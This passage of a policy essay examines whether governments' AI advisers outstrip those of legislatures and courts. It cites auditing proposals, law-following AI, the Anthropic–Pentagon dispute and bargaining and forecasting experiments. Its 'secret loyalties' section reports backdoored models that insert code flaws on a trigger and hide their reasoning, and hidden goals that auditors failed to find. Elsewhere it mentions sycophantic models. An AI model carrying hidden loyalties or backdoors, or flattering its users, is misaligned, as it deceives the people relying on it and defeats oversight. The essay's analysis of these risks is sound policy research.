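A plan can fail at any step, so its critics may need to find only one flaw. A court can strike down a decision because of a single legal defect, and one false figure can discredit a minister's testimony. Under Caputo's proposal, an agency that had passed its audit could still lose in court to somebody who found a specific fault, such as a bias that its own tests had missed. A challenge based only on the claim that AI is untrustworthy would fail.

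Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the effects of advanced AI, gave a similar example from computer security in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours. Russia or China cannot find every weakness in a large American software product, but if their experts find one deliberate back door, they can stop trusting the supplier.

His example also shows the weakness of the argument, because failing to find a back door is only weak evidence that none exists. If a committee's model finds nothing wrong with the canal accounts, the committee cannot tell whether the accounts are honest or the model is too weak. Researchers study this problem in experiments where weaker judges assess stronger models.

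The ministry can also search for flaws first, by asking its own model to attack the draft as the committee's model would, and then fix the flaws it finds. If both sides have equal AI, most of the easily fixed flaws will be gone before the committee sees the document. The committee will mainly find flaws that redrafting can't remove, such as the lack of any law permitting the spending. Those are the most important flaws, so the asymmetry does help overseers, but much less than it would if the executive published its first drafts.

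Overseers also need a remedy once they have found a fault. Caputo himself thinks courts should sometimes send a faulty decision back to the agency without cancelling it, because cancelling it could harm millions of people the fault didn't affect. That may be right for disability benefits, but in the canal case it would let the ministry keep digging while it corrected the decision.

### Slow executives

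Overseers may also gain time because governments adopt technology slowly. In *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a brief for the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, Mahmood (2026) finds that the federal government is not fully prepared for AI and blames dysfunctional procurement, slow hiring and pay caps. Agencies also have old computer systems and scattered data. Officials who try new tools risk blame for failure and get little reward for success.

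The evidence that the public sector is slow to adopt AI is weaker than it was. In Gallup polling reported by Smart Cities Dive, 43 percent of American public employees used AI at least a few times a year in late 2025, up from 17 percent in mid-2023, though only 21 percent used it several times a week or more. In another Gallup comparison, reported by Allwork.Space, 37 percent of public-sector workers said their organisation had a defined AI strategy, against 53 percent in the private sector. A survey of 185 officials by GovAI (2026), a research organisation that studies AI policy, found that by October 2026 most government workers used AI daily for routine tasks, but distrust of its accuracy and security was holding back wider adoption.

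Caputo cites an official inventory in which American agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI, 445 of them "high-impact". AI use is also common outside America, though officials doubt that it achieves much. ITIF's *Over 70% of Public Servants Worldwide Use AI* (2026) describes a Google-sponsored survey of 3,335 public servants in ten countries, in which only 18 percent said that governments were using AI effectively.

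These figures compare governments with businesses or with their own past, not executives with their overseers. Legislatures and courts are also public bodies, and they share many of the habits that make governments slow to adopt AI. Slow adoption also does little to delay DiNapoli's single presidential adviser, and it offers no protection against the leaders of AI companies, who can use their own models before anyone else.

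Adopting AI slowly is also risky. An agency that falls behind will struggle to supervise AI companies, and one that has put off adoption for years may automate in a hurry during a crisis, with fewer safeguards than it would have built earlier. Overseers would then have to learn to follow the new system during that crisis.

### Advisers that every side can trust

Shulman's main argument in the interview is that rival parties could come to rely on the same honest answers from AI, rather than the executive and the committee each relying on its own model.

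He imagines computer scientists on the left and on the right each training a model to predict events accurately, or examining an existing one. They would then use interpretability techniques, methods for studying what happens inside a neural network, to find what the model treats as true. If models that rival parties had checked independently all gave the same answer, even voters who didn't understand the technical work would have good reason to believe it. He compares this to scientists of different religions agreeing on when the dinosaurs lived. The shared answer would be a *Schelling point*, an outcome people can settle on without negotiating. A newspaper could print it beside each party's claims, and a watchdog organisation could check a billion claims this way.

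His longest example is the Covid-19 pandemic. President Trump wanted a vaccine before the 2020 election, and Shulman thinks an honest AI adviser could have shown him where the process would stall, including at committees that went home for the weekend instead of deciding. Politicians could also have cited its advice to protect themselves from blame for risky but sensible decisions.

The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, asked whether Trump's opponents would have consulted their own advisers on how to *slow* the vaccine. Shulman replied that many people would find this horrible, and that such sabotage depends on voters blaming the wrong side, which fewer would do if they had honest AI too. He thinks that even 5 percent of voters voting on this basis could have an enormous effect.

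This is a good answer about tactics that depend on confusion, but it has less force against tactics that work in plain view. Every voter could know that the chair will not fight the canal because two locks are in her district, and she still would not fight it. Accurate advice for both sides would prevent some disputes that start from a misjudgment, but would otherwise leave the stronger side as strong as before. A president who learned from a trusted model that a court would halt the transfers in time might not attempt them. But if the model predicted that the court would act too late, the president would be encouraged and the legislature might give up.

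Shulman's best guess is that AI will greatly improve public understanding, but he doesn't think trust will come automatically. People like news that flatters their side. Most voters couldn't judge a model from its source code, so each faction would need people it trusts among those who build or audit the models. He suggested Republicans might trust Elon Musk's Grok but doubt a rival company's chatbot. Someone could also train a model to behave well until it receives a secret code word, and he said nobody could yet reliably rule this out.

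He expects this to be relatively easy once AI is a mature technology and every party can build its own adviser from textbook knowledge. It is harder before then, when one country or company has a large lead. Those behind cannot check the leader's model for themselves, and the leader will be reluctant to hand it over because it provides much of the leader's bargaining power. He also expects people at the top of a government to have AI that their own allies have built or at least audited. An opposition party may have to wait longer for an adviser it can trust, and until then it would rely on a model that its opponents had vouched for.

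## The view that matching the executive's AI is the wrong remedy

Some critics of parity think overseers mostly fail because they lack the will or the legal power to act, so a committee might not use even excellent AI advice. Others think it would be safer to limit what the executive's AI may do than to give the executive's opponents the same AI. The two positions are compatible, and Rozenshtein has some sympathy with both.

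### Overseers who know and do not act

In the canal example, the committee's chair protests but goes no further, because two of the locks are in her district. Party loyalty restrains legislators in the same way on a larger scale, because exposing a president of their own party may damage the party's chances, and their own, at the next election. Rozenshtein concedes that this weakens his own proposals to give Congress and the courts more technical experts, and warns that "technical expertise doesn't guarantee political will". He adds that both parties want presidential power when they hold the presidency.

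Even overseers who want to constrain the president may lack the power to do so. A president can veto any bill that restricts the presidency, and Rozenshtein finds it very hard to imagine two thirds of each chamber voting to override. If such a bill became law, the president would carry it out and could interpret it narrowly. Judges often defer when a president invokes national security. The Supreme Court upheld Lincoln's blockade of Southern ports, the treatment of Japanese Americans in *Korematsu* and the first Trump administration's travel bans.

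Better advice would probably have changed little in those cases, because dissenting judges set out the arguments against the government each time. *Korematsu* is a partial exception. The government's lawyers withheld intelligence reports that contradicted the army's claims, and the Court might have ruled differently if it had seen them. But those reports were official information, which a better model could not have supplied.

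If the will to investigate matters most, oversight should increase when the president's opponents win the legislature, even if they know no more than their predecessors. The evidence is mixed but leans that way. David Mayhew's *Divided We Govern* (1991) found that Congress held major investigations of the executive about as often when one party controlled both branches as when control was split. Douglas Kriner and Eric Schickler's *Investigating the President* (2016) covered a longer period and found more investigation under divided control, mainly in the House. Kosar also observes that a committee's choice of topics reflects the interests of its chair and the chair's party.

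The will to oversee therefore comes and goes, and overseers need to be competent when they have it. Fewer than 20 percent of House committee staff stay in their jobs for more than five years, according to Kosar, and hardly any get to specialise. A new majority eager to investigate could use AI to make up for some of this inexperience.

Better information can also make it harder to do nothing. A chair can ignore a rumour about the canal more easily than a ledger showing four transfers to the same project, particularly if a newspaper has printed the ledger. Kriner and Schickler found that investigations lowered presidents' approval ratings, which gives a president some reason to avoid provoking one. In the 1970s, the Senate's Church Committee exposed abuses by the intelligence agencies, and Congress then passed a law to control surveillance.

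This reply depends on voters caring about what they learn. The chair's own voters may approve of the locks. Better advice would therefore be most useful to overseers who already have a motive to act, such as an opposition party or a plaintiff, and least useful to a majority that wants the president to succeed.

### Asking Congress first

When Congress fails to act, the executive usually benefits. *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe 2026) proposes a rule that would reverse this. Cullen O'Keefe also co-wrote *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, and his proposal is part of a wider research agenda on AI in the executive branch.

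Under his plan, Congress would list the government functions most open to abuse, which he calls "Protected Use Cases", and ban AI from them by default. His candidates include criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and military deployments at home. A president who wanted to use AI for one of these would send Congress a detailed proposal describing the system, its test results, its safeguards and its permitted users. After negotiations, Congress would vote on an ordinary law to allow that one deployment. The law could set an expiry date or make the permission lapse if an agency broke a condition. Officials who deliberately went ahead without permission, and vendors who deliberately helped them, would face civil and criminal penalties.

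Congress would exempt narrow AI systems in advance. It would also exempt testing and development, because an agency can't propose a system it hasn't been allowed to build. O'Keefe would fund prototypes generously so that vendors take part despite the risk of rejection.

O'Keefe compares the process to the Senate's confirmation of senior officials. The Senate doesn't vet every clerk, because one bad clerk can do only limited harm. But if one AI system did the work of a whole department, its design would matter at least as much as the choice of the department's head. He imagines a system that combines purchased data, camera footage and mortgage applications, finds thousands of unnoticed crimes, and recommends whom to prosecute. A malicious government could use it to target opponents and spare allies, and the victims would struggle to prove this in court.

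The plan's main attraction is that deadlock would favour Congress. At present, Congress usually needs two thirds of both chambers to stop a president who is determined to use a system. Under O'Keefe's rule, the president would need a majority in both chambers to start using one. The rule would be difficult to pass, since a president could veto it. Forethought suggests putting rules on government AI into the annual defence and intelligence bills, which Congress has to pass anyway and a president would find harder to veto.

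O'Keefe takes seriously the objection that a gridlocked and unpopular Congress would judge these systems badly and hold back useful ones. He replies that a transformed executive branch without stronger oversight would be disastrous. He proposes a Congressional AI Research Office, in which each party would have its own experts, with security clearances and secure computers for classified proposals. Unlike Caputo, he does not want Congress to rely on the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Even this alternative to parity therefore needs well-advised overseers, but their task would be easier because they could examine a system before anyone used it and would not have to respond to each new move by a better-advised president.

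Strategic advice is not among O'Keefe's candidates, so the model that planned the canal transfers would probably not need permission. Congress could try to add strategic advice, but officials could easily disguise a request for it as office work, and a president would probably argue that Congress has no right to decide which people or AI systems the president consults.

### Models that refuse unlawful orders

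Law-following AI builds the limit into the model. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) develops the idea for AI agents that can do computer-based work as well as human experts. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) considers the paper's main legal innovation to be that an agent could have legal duties without the rights of a legal person. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* that before a government gives an AI agent any official power, somebody must verify that the agent will obey the law even when told not to.

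The aim is to preserve a check that human officials provide now. Forethought cites South Korea in 2024, when several military commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis.

This safeguard works best against blatantly illegal acts, such as cancelling an election, and would probably not have stopped the canal plan. O'Keefe admits that the law will always have gaps and that "clever AIs will be good at finding them".

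Somebody must also decide what the law requires. If the model follows the Office of Legal Counsel, the president's own lawyers can change what it will do by writing a new opinion. If it follows the courts, they will often not have ruled on the question. If it uses its own judgment, whoever trained it has much influence over what the government may do. Forethought lists other open questions, such as which laws the model should obey and how it should judge whether an action is likely to break one. A model that refused only when the law was certain could be too permissive, while one that refused whenever there was doubt could be nearly useless to an agency.

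O'Keefe and his co-authors call their account "only a first step". Forethought also mentions a more modest rule, under which government AI would refuse to help undermine the constitutional order. Even this rule is hard to apply, because presidents who stretch their powers nearly always say they are defending the constitution.

### Rules that companies write

AI companies already publish rules for how their models should behave, and some of these rules deal with power. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 forbids Claude to help any person or group, including Anthropic, seize extreme and illegitimate control over society. In less extreme cases, Claude is supposed to consider whether someone is seeking power by a fair process, whether courts, elections and other checks still apply, and whether the person is acting openly. OpenAI's Model Spec prohibits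 using its models for mass surveillance or to erode participation in civic processes.

Anthropic's tests go further than the law. The canal plan may be legal, but it depends on hiding four transfers from a committee, and a model trained to favor openness might refuse to design it. But ordinary politics also involves a lot of secrecy. An opposition party planning a surprise vote does not want to announce it. Chatbots have already refused some legislators' political requests, and a rule strict enough to stop the canal plan might also leave overseers with a worse adviser.

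These rules also may not apply to the government's version of a model. Anthropic wrote its constitution for its general-access models and acknowledged that some specialised models do not fully fit it. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, describes an example from 2025. The commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic then worked with the agency to enable the uses it needed. That was sensible for disease research, but it also shows that an important customer can negotiate over refusals.

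The Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work. The limits on using it for surveillance and autonomous weapons existed only in a contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see the Pentagon's prompts. A contractual limit inside a classified system therefore depends on the customer's honesty, or on an insider willing to report a breach.

Classification would weaken refusals trained into a model less, because they stay in the model wherever it runs. But outsiders still could not tell whether officials had found a way around the refusals or had switched to a model that refuses less. Rozenshtein warns that classification could also exempt government AI from audits. Congress would need staff with security clearances and a right to inspect the system, as O'Keefe proposes.

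### Secret loyalties in government models

Published limits offer little protection if a model has a secret loyalty to the executive. Such a loyalty can shape any answer, unlike a back door, which affects a model only when a particular trigger appears.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* recounts two experiments that show how hard it is to find or remove hidden behaviour. In 2024, researchers trained models to write normal code when told that the year was 2023 but to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Simple attempts to remove the behaviour failed and led the models to hide their reasoning. In the other experiment, researchers gave a model a hidden goal and asked teams of auditors to find it. Auditors succeeded only when they had the training data and the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A team that could only ask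 the model questions failed, and a congressional committee with an ordinary subscription has no more access than that team had.

The American government has bodies that can test models more thoroughly, including the National Security Agency, but they belong to the executive branch. They have much less reason to look for loyalty to the president than for loyalty to a company or a foreign government. The executive also awards contracts, licenses chip exports and brings antitrust cases, so a company might adjust its model to please the president without being asked. The foundation cites no case of this happening. The nearest precedent it cites is the Biden administration's pressure on social media companies to remove posts about the pandemic.

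It recommends that Congress give the Government Accountability Office, or a similarly independent body, the legal right to test models used in government. AI companies might welcome this, because they could tell an official who asked for a back door that inspectors would find it. That answer would be convincing only if the inspectors had the weights and training data and tested the version that officials used.

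### How the Pentagon punished a vendor

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon tested whether a vendor can keep its limits when the executive objects. The Pentagon had used Claude since 2024 and had cleared Anthropic for classified work after 18 months of vetting. In late 2025 it demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI had made possible.

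On February 24, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it didn't, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label Congress had created to protect military systems from sabotage by adversaries. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions, which would treat the company as essential rather than as a danger to national security.

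Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. The Pentagon wrote its justification afterwards, in a four-page memo dated March 2. Two days later, the memo's author emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures in March and ruled against the government in August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a chance to respond beforehand. The memo had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but the company had no technical way to do so. Lin held that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier but could not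 impose these penalties.

The appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on the other designation. In April it refused to suspend that designation, citing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" and the danger of judges managing military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25 it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority rejected the claim of retaliation and took seriously Hegseth's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations.

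That reasoning could also count against law-following AI. A model that refuses unlawful orders may also stop in the middle of an operation, and an executive could call that unreliable. The two rulings also show how hard it would be for such a model to recognize an unlawful order. If Hegseth had asked it in February to draft the designations, it would have had to predict whether they would be found retaliatory, a question on which federal judges later disagreed.

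Thayer (2026) defends the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, arguing that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that it creates uncertainty for the military if it reserves control over lawful uses of a vital product. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power" over military decisions. The objection to letting vendors set the limits is serious, since voters can replace a president but not Anthropic's chief executive. It justifies finding another supplier, but not forbidding military contractors to buy Claude for unrelated work.

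In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the judges relied on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling when Congress's own words pointed to different threats. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed decisions favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in mid-November.

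An executive can therefore punish a vendor for setting limits, at least for a time. Anthropic told the Northern District of California that the full set of measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. A smaller company might have given in. The Pentagon also had alternatives. Hegseth said many other vendors had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic.

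But Anthropic had some bargaining power because its models were so good. In April, while the Pentagon was still defending the designations, White House officials were discussing cooperation on the company's new Mythos model, and the National Security Agency had reportedly begun using it.

Limits set by Congress would give a vendor more protection than limits it set for itself. Under O'Keefe's plan, a company that deliberately supplied AI for a banned use would itself face penalties. A vendor asked to do this could tell the Pentagon that the law required it to refuse, and other vendors could not lawfully take its place.

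## Whether better AI advice wins political contests

Even if executives get better AI advice than their overseers, the advantage matters only as far as advice affects who wins. The Tullock contest formula expresses this simply. It takes its name from the economist Gordon Tullock, who used it to study lobbying, and it gives the probability that side A beats side B:

P(A wins) = a^r / (a^r + b^r)

In Tullock's model, a and b are what each side spends. They can also stand for the quality of each side's advice, with r for how much that quality affects who wins. If r is 0, advice makes no difference and each side wins half the time. If A's advice is twice as good as B's, A wins about 55 percent of the time when r is 0.3, 67 percent when r is 1, and 89 percent when r is 3.

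People who disagree about the advisory gap implicitly assume different values of r, though none of them uses the formula. Hadshar's scenario of gradual loss of control requires a high r, because the side with the best models has to keep winning without using force. Critics who think overseers mainly lack the will to act assume a low r, since a committee chair who does not want to fight will lose however good the adviser is. Rozenshtein's argument would hold even if r were low, because the president he describes gains mostly by commanding the bureaucracy. Caputo's optimism depends more on a and b, since he expects AI to help overseers catch up.

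Nobody can measure r directly, because advice has no unit of quality. If a model is twice as good as its rival on one scale and four times as good on another, r must be half as large on the second scale to give the same odds. The formula therefore can't predict a vote. But it does show that a good experiment would give one side a better model, change nothing else, and measure how much the result changes.

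### Bargaining through unequal models

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) comes close to that design. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about which belongings they wanted to sell and what they might buy. Each person's AI agent then got $100 to spend and haggled with the other agents without consulting anyone. Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two, Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's frontier model at the time, represented everyone. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead.

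People with Opus agents completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku agents. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The average price was about $20, so these were differences of 12 or 13 percent. The same buyer paid $38 for a broken folding bike when Haiku sold it and $65 when Opus did. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference.

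The people with the weaker model did not notice. On a scale where 4 meant a fair deal, participants rated the Opus agents' deals 4.05 on average and the Haiku agents' deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred what Opus got them and 11 preferred what Haiku got them, a split that could easily be chance.

This supports the fear that overseers could lose control gradually, because a committee that gave away a little in every negotiation might be just as content. But the participants were colleagues trading ping-pong balls, and nobody told them they had done badly. Journalists and an opposition party will tell a committee when it has done badly, and the committee can compare this year's budget with last year's.

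Other experiments suggest that a better model helps more in some positions than in others. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) simulated bargaining between buyers and sellers in supply chains. GPT-5.2 captured more of the profit than the weaker GPT-5-mini whether it was buying or selling, largely because it held out for more rounds. Between models from different companies, however, capability alone did not determine which did better. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found that larger models got better deals, but that the seller's model mattered much more than the buyer's. When the seller used the very old GPT-3.5, the best and worst buyers differed by only 2.6 percent on the study's measure of bargaining strength.

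In politics, how long each side can hold out depends heavily on the calendar and on who has already acted. A president whose contractors are already digging a canal can wait longer than a legislature that wants to stop them, and using an AI model that bargains more patiently would not change that.

### People who are free to ignore the advice

An AI agent that bargains alone uses its full ability in every move. But presidents and committee chairs make their own decisions, and much of the AI advice they receive may not affect those decisions.

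Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) measured this loss in *Choose Your Agent*. They had 243 people trade coloured chips in groups of three, with the chips worth different amounts to each player. Everyone played one game with an advisor that recommended moves, one with a coach that commented on moves the player had drafted, and one with a delegate that could move in the player's place. All three used Gemini 2.5 Flash. Playing by itself in simulation, the model captured about 60 percent of the possible gains, compared with 54 percent for people without AI.

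Access to the advisor raised a group's share of the possible gains by only 0.6 percentage points, not a detectable effect. Access to the delegate raised it by 8.4 points, but this result was no longer statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Trades that began with the advisor's help created more value than trades players devised alone, but players often changed or ignored the advice and went back to cautious swaps. They still liked the advisor best. For another game, 44 percent would choose it and 19 percent would choose the delegate. The rules may have exaggerated the problem, because each turn lasted a minute and the AI took about ten seconds of it.

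If leaders behave like these players, r is low for advice and higher for AI that acts on a leader's behalf. But all three players in each game had the same access to AI, so the experiment did not test what happens when only one side has an adviser.

*Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues, 2024) tested AI advice in Diplomacy, a board game that resembles politics, in which seven powers negotiate and then all move at once. The advice came from CICERO, an AI that Meta built for the game. Each turn, a random draw decided whether a player got suggested moves, suggested messages, both or neither. Over twelve games with 41 players, beginners who barely knew the rules played at about the veterans' level when they had both kinds of advice. Beginners accepted about a third of the suggested moves, while veterans accepted 6.4 percent.

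That result favours overseers, whose staff are often the less experienced side. An experiment with small business owners in Kenya suggests the opposite. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* reports that giving a random selection of them an assistant built on GPT-4, a model from 2023, had no detectable average effect on revenue or profit. Owners who had been doing badly did nearly 10 percent worse with the assistant, while those who had been doing well may have gained more than 15 percent. Both groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2026), who ran the experiment, explain in *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* that the weaker owners followed generic or misleading advice because they lacked the judgment to filter it out.

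The difference probably arose because CICERO chose moves so well that a beginner could safely copy them, whereas a shopkeeper had to know which of GPT-4's suggestions suited the shop. Giving both sides the same model therefore helps the weaker side catch up if the advice is reliable enough to follow blindly, but may widen the gap if the advice still needs filtering, because the side with better staff will get more out of it. Current models need less filtering than GPT-4 did, but political advice depends on local knowledge that a model may not have, such as which committee chair has two navigation locks in her district.

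People can also learn to use AI better. *Mapping AI into Production* describes an experiment with 515 startups, some of which learned how other firms had reorganised their work around AI. The startups that learned this found 44 percent more uses for AI and earned 1.9 times as much revenue as the rest. The difference in revenue was largest in the top tenth of outcomes.

Overseers have taken part in one large experiment. For *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) built an AI assistant for Pakistan's trial courts and randomly assigned 1,559 judges to three groups. One group got the assistant and training in how to use it, another got the assistant and a general course on technology and law, and the third got only the course. Judges trained to use the assistant used it four times as much as those who got it with the general course. In a district with a typical share of judges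 trained to use the assistant, courts resolved 6.3 percent more cases a year, and appeals fell slightly.

The judges mostly used AI to ask about legal concepts and get help with drafting, which is office work rather than an attempt to outwit anyone. Even there, the benefit depends on the task. *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025) found that AI raised the quality of public servants' work on documents by 17 percent but lowered the quality of their data analysis by 12 percent.

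### Predicting what others will do

Strategic advice includes forecasts of other people's reactions, and AI has almost caught up with the best human forecasters. The forecasting site Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best AI bots. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals' lead fell from 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 to 0.26 points by summer 2026. The remaining lead is small enough that it could easily be due to chance.

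In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding records of prediction. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the comparison relies on superforecasters' predictions last collected in 2024. Live tournaments avoid this problem and have produced similar results. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, found AI agents in five of the top ten places in Metaculus's summer tournament that August. He works with a company that makes one of the competing systems, but a year earlier he had written that AI could not match the best human forecasters.

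A president could already hire the best human forecasters, so a model that only equals them adds mostly speed and convenience. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander got a forecast in five minutes for $8, when a human team might have taken weeks and charged tens of thousands of dollars. So an opposition party that could never have paid for such a team gains more than the president. But it would have to choose its system carefully, because the ten best bots almost matched the Metaculus professionals, while a team of all 274 bots trailed them by 12 points.

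Whether forecasting could give one side a large advantage depends on how predictable politics is. Alexander quotes Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who predict that AI will never be meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, because so much of the remaining uncertainty is due to chance. If they are right, both sides will soon reach the same limit on accuracy, and a better model will add little. But Alexander expects AI to forecast much better than the best humans within a year if the trend continues.

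The questions in forecasting tournaments also concern events that the forecasters cannot influence, whereas in politics a forecast can affect the outcome. For example, a committee that learns that the president expects it to give way may decide not to.

### Simulated crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three AI models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. Claude Sonnet 4 won all its games against the other models when there was no deadline, but only a third when there was one. GPT-5.2 won none of its games without a deadline and three quarters of those with one. When the two played each other, Claude won all three games without a deadline and lost all three with one.

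These numbers are small, and no person was taking the models' advice, but the results cast doubt on whether a single figure can describe an adviser's quality. Claude Sonnet 4 won the most games overall despite being older than GPT-5.2. A budget fight usually has a deadline and an investigation often does not, so the best adviser for the president's budget office might be a poor one for a committee of inquiry.

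The contest formula also assumes that one side wins. In Payne's games, no model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, and threats led to further escalation more often than to compliance. If a president and a legislature both took advice like that, they might shut down the government and both lose.

Experiments with people in such games are scarcer. In November 2025, George Mason University's National Security Institute had NATO defence attachés play against an AI adversary in an imaginary Arctic crisis. The institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) says the aim was to see whether AI could convincingly imitate a state, so the game did not test the attachés' decisions. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared language models with more than 100 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. In Payne's summary, the models of that time were significantly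 more aggressive than the experts and easily swayed by how the scenario was framed. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New research* (2024) described a simulated car industry in which AI earned better results than human players but faltered when something unpredictable happened. Models have improved a great deal since, but political crises still consist mostly of unplanned events.

### Flattery and overconfidence

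A model that flatters its user gives worse advice, however capable it is. Companies train models partly on what users like, and users like it when a model agrees with them. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update because it had made the model too flattering. Alexander complains that a chatbot may still infer a user's opinion from earlier conversations and repeat it back.

In strategy, flattery does the most damage to forecasts of what opponents will do. A president who is sure that the legislature will give in may get a detailed, well-written plan that assumes it will. Nobody appears to have measured how much this harms a leader's results in a real or simulated contest. In the nearest experiment, which concerns overconfidence, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), in *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, asked nearly 300 managers and business executives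 to forecast the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia. Those who then consulted ChatGPT became more optimistic and less accurate, while those who talked to colleagues became more cautious and more accurate. Flattery may not have caused this, because a fluent, detailed answer can make people overconfident without praising them.

Flattery from an AI model may hurt executives more than overseers. A legislative committee includes members of a rival party who will attack a bad plan, while a president's staff may hesitate to. A president could remove much of the problem by asking the model to argue the other side's case, but the leaders who most need to hear that case are probably the least likely to ask for it.

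### Facts and powers that the model lacks

Even an honest adviser is limited by what it knows. The interviews in Project Deal lasted less than ten minutes, and one agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had. Executives should have an advantage because they hold official information that overseers lack, but they may not get the full benefit if they let AI bargain for them. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) had five models bargain as buyers and sellers when one side had information the other lacked. With every model, the informed side did worse, although standard theory predicts it will do better. Perhaps models trained to be honest reveal too much. A president who reads the model's advice in private and then negotiates in person would avoid that problem.

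Executives also have powers that do not depend on advice. None of these experiments pitted a legislature against an executive, and no published study appears to have done so, but the record of American vetoes gives some idea of how much those powers matter. Congress has overridden fewer than one in ten regular presidential vetoes.

The contest formula can include such an advantage if the executive's side is multiplied by a number k:

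P(executive wins) = k × a^r / (k × a^r + b^r)

Suppose that k is 3. With equal advice, the executive wins 75 percent of the time. If the legislature's advice is twice as good as the executive's, the executive still wins 71 percent of the time when r is 0.3 and 60 percent when r is 1. With that advantage, the legislature wins most contests only if advice is very decisive. When r is 3, for example, the executive wins 27 percent of the time.

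The experiments with human users suggest that r is currently nearer the low end, because people ignore so much of the advice they get. But r could rise if leaders came to trust the advice or let AI act for them, as hinted by the chip traders' results with the delegate. A gap in advice would then be more dangerous, but parity would also be more valuable to overseers.

Counting wins may also miss the defeats that good advice prevents. If an adviser persuades a president to drop a plan that the courts would block, the president avoids a loss, and opponents may never learn that they could have won.

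## How large the gap is and who controls it

Nobody has measured the quality of the advice available to the American president and Congress (*a* and *b* in the contest formula). Public records show fairly well which models each side can use and since when, but there is much less evidence about the data and inference compute each side uses to answer a question. The executive leads on most of the six parts of the advisory gap. But Congress has caused a good deal of its own lag, and the 30 days of early access to some models that the government can now get is probably among the executive's smaller advantages.

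### Early access under Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026, after new models had proved alarmingly good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The order is about cybersecurity and does not mention strategic advice. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, based on a classified test, which models are skilled enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the federal government access to such a model for up to 30 days before "other trusted partners" get it, and can choose those partners together with the government.

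Because the public gets the model last, the government's lead over an ordinary congressional office is up to 30 days plus however long the partners have it before the public does.

Developers take part voluntarily, and the order does not authorise any mandatory licence. The law firm WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* notes that the government gets no veto and that developers still decide when to release a model. Before the order, Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed to let the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, see their major models before release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The order adds classified testing by the national security agencies.

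The order also directs agencies to help others get covered models for defending their networks. The examples include rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, but not Congress or the courts. A company could still offer Congress a model early, since the order doesn't forbid it.

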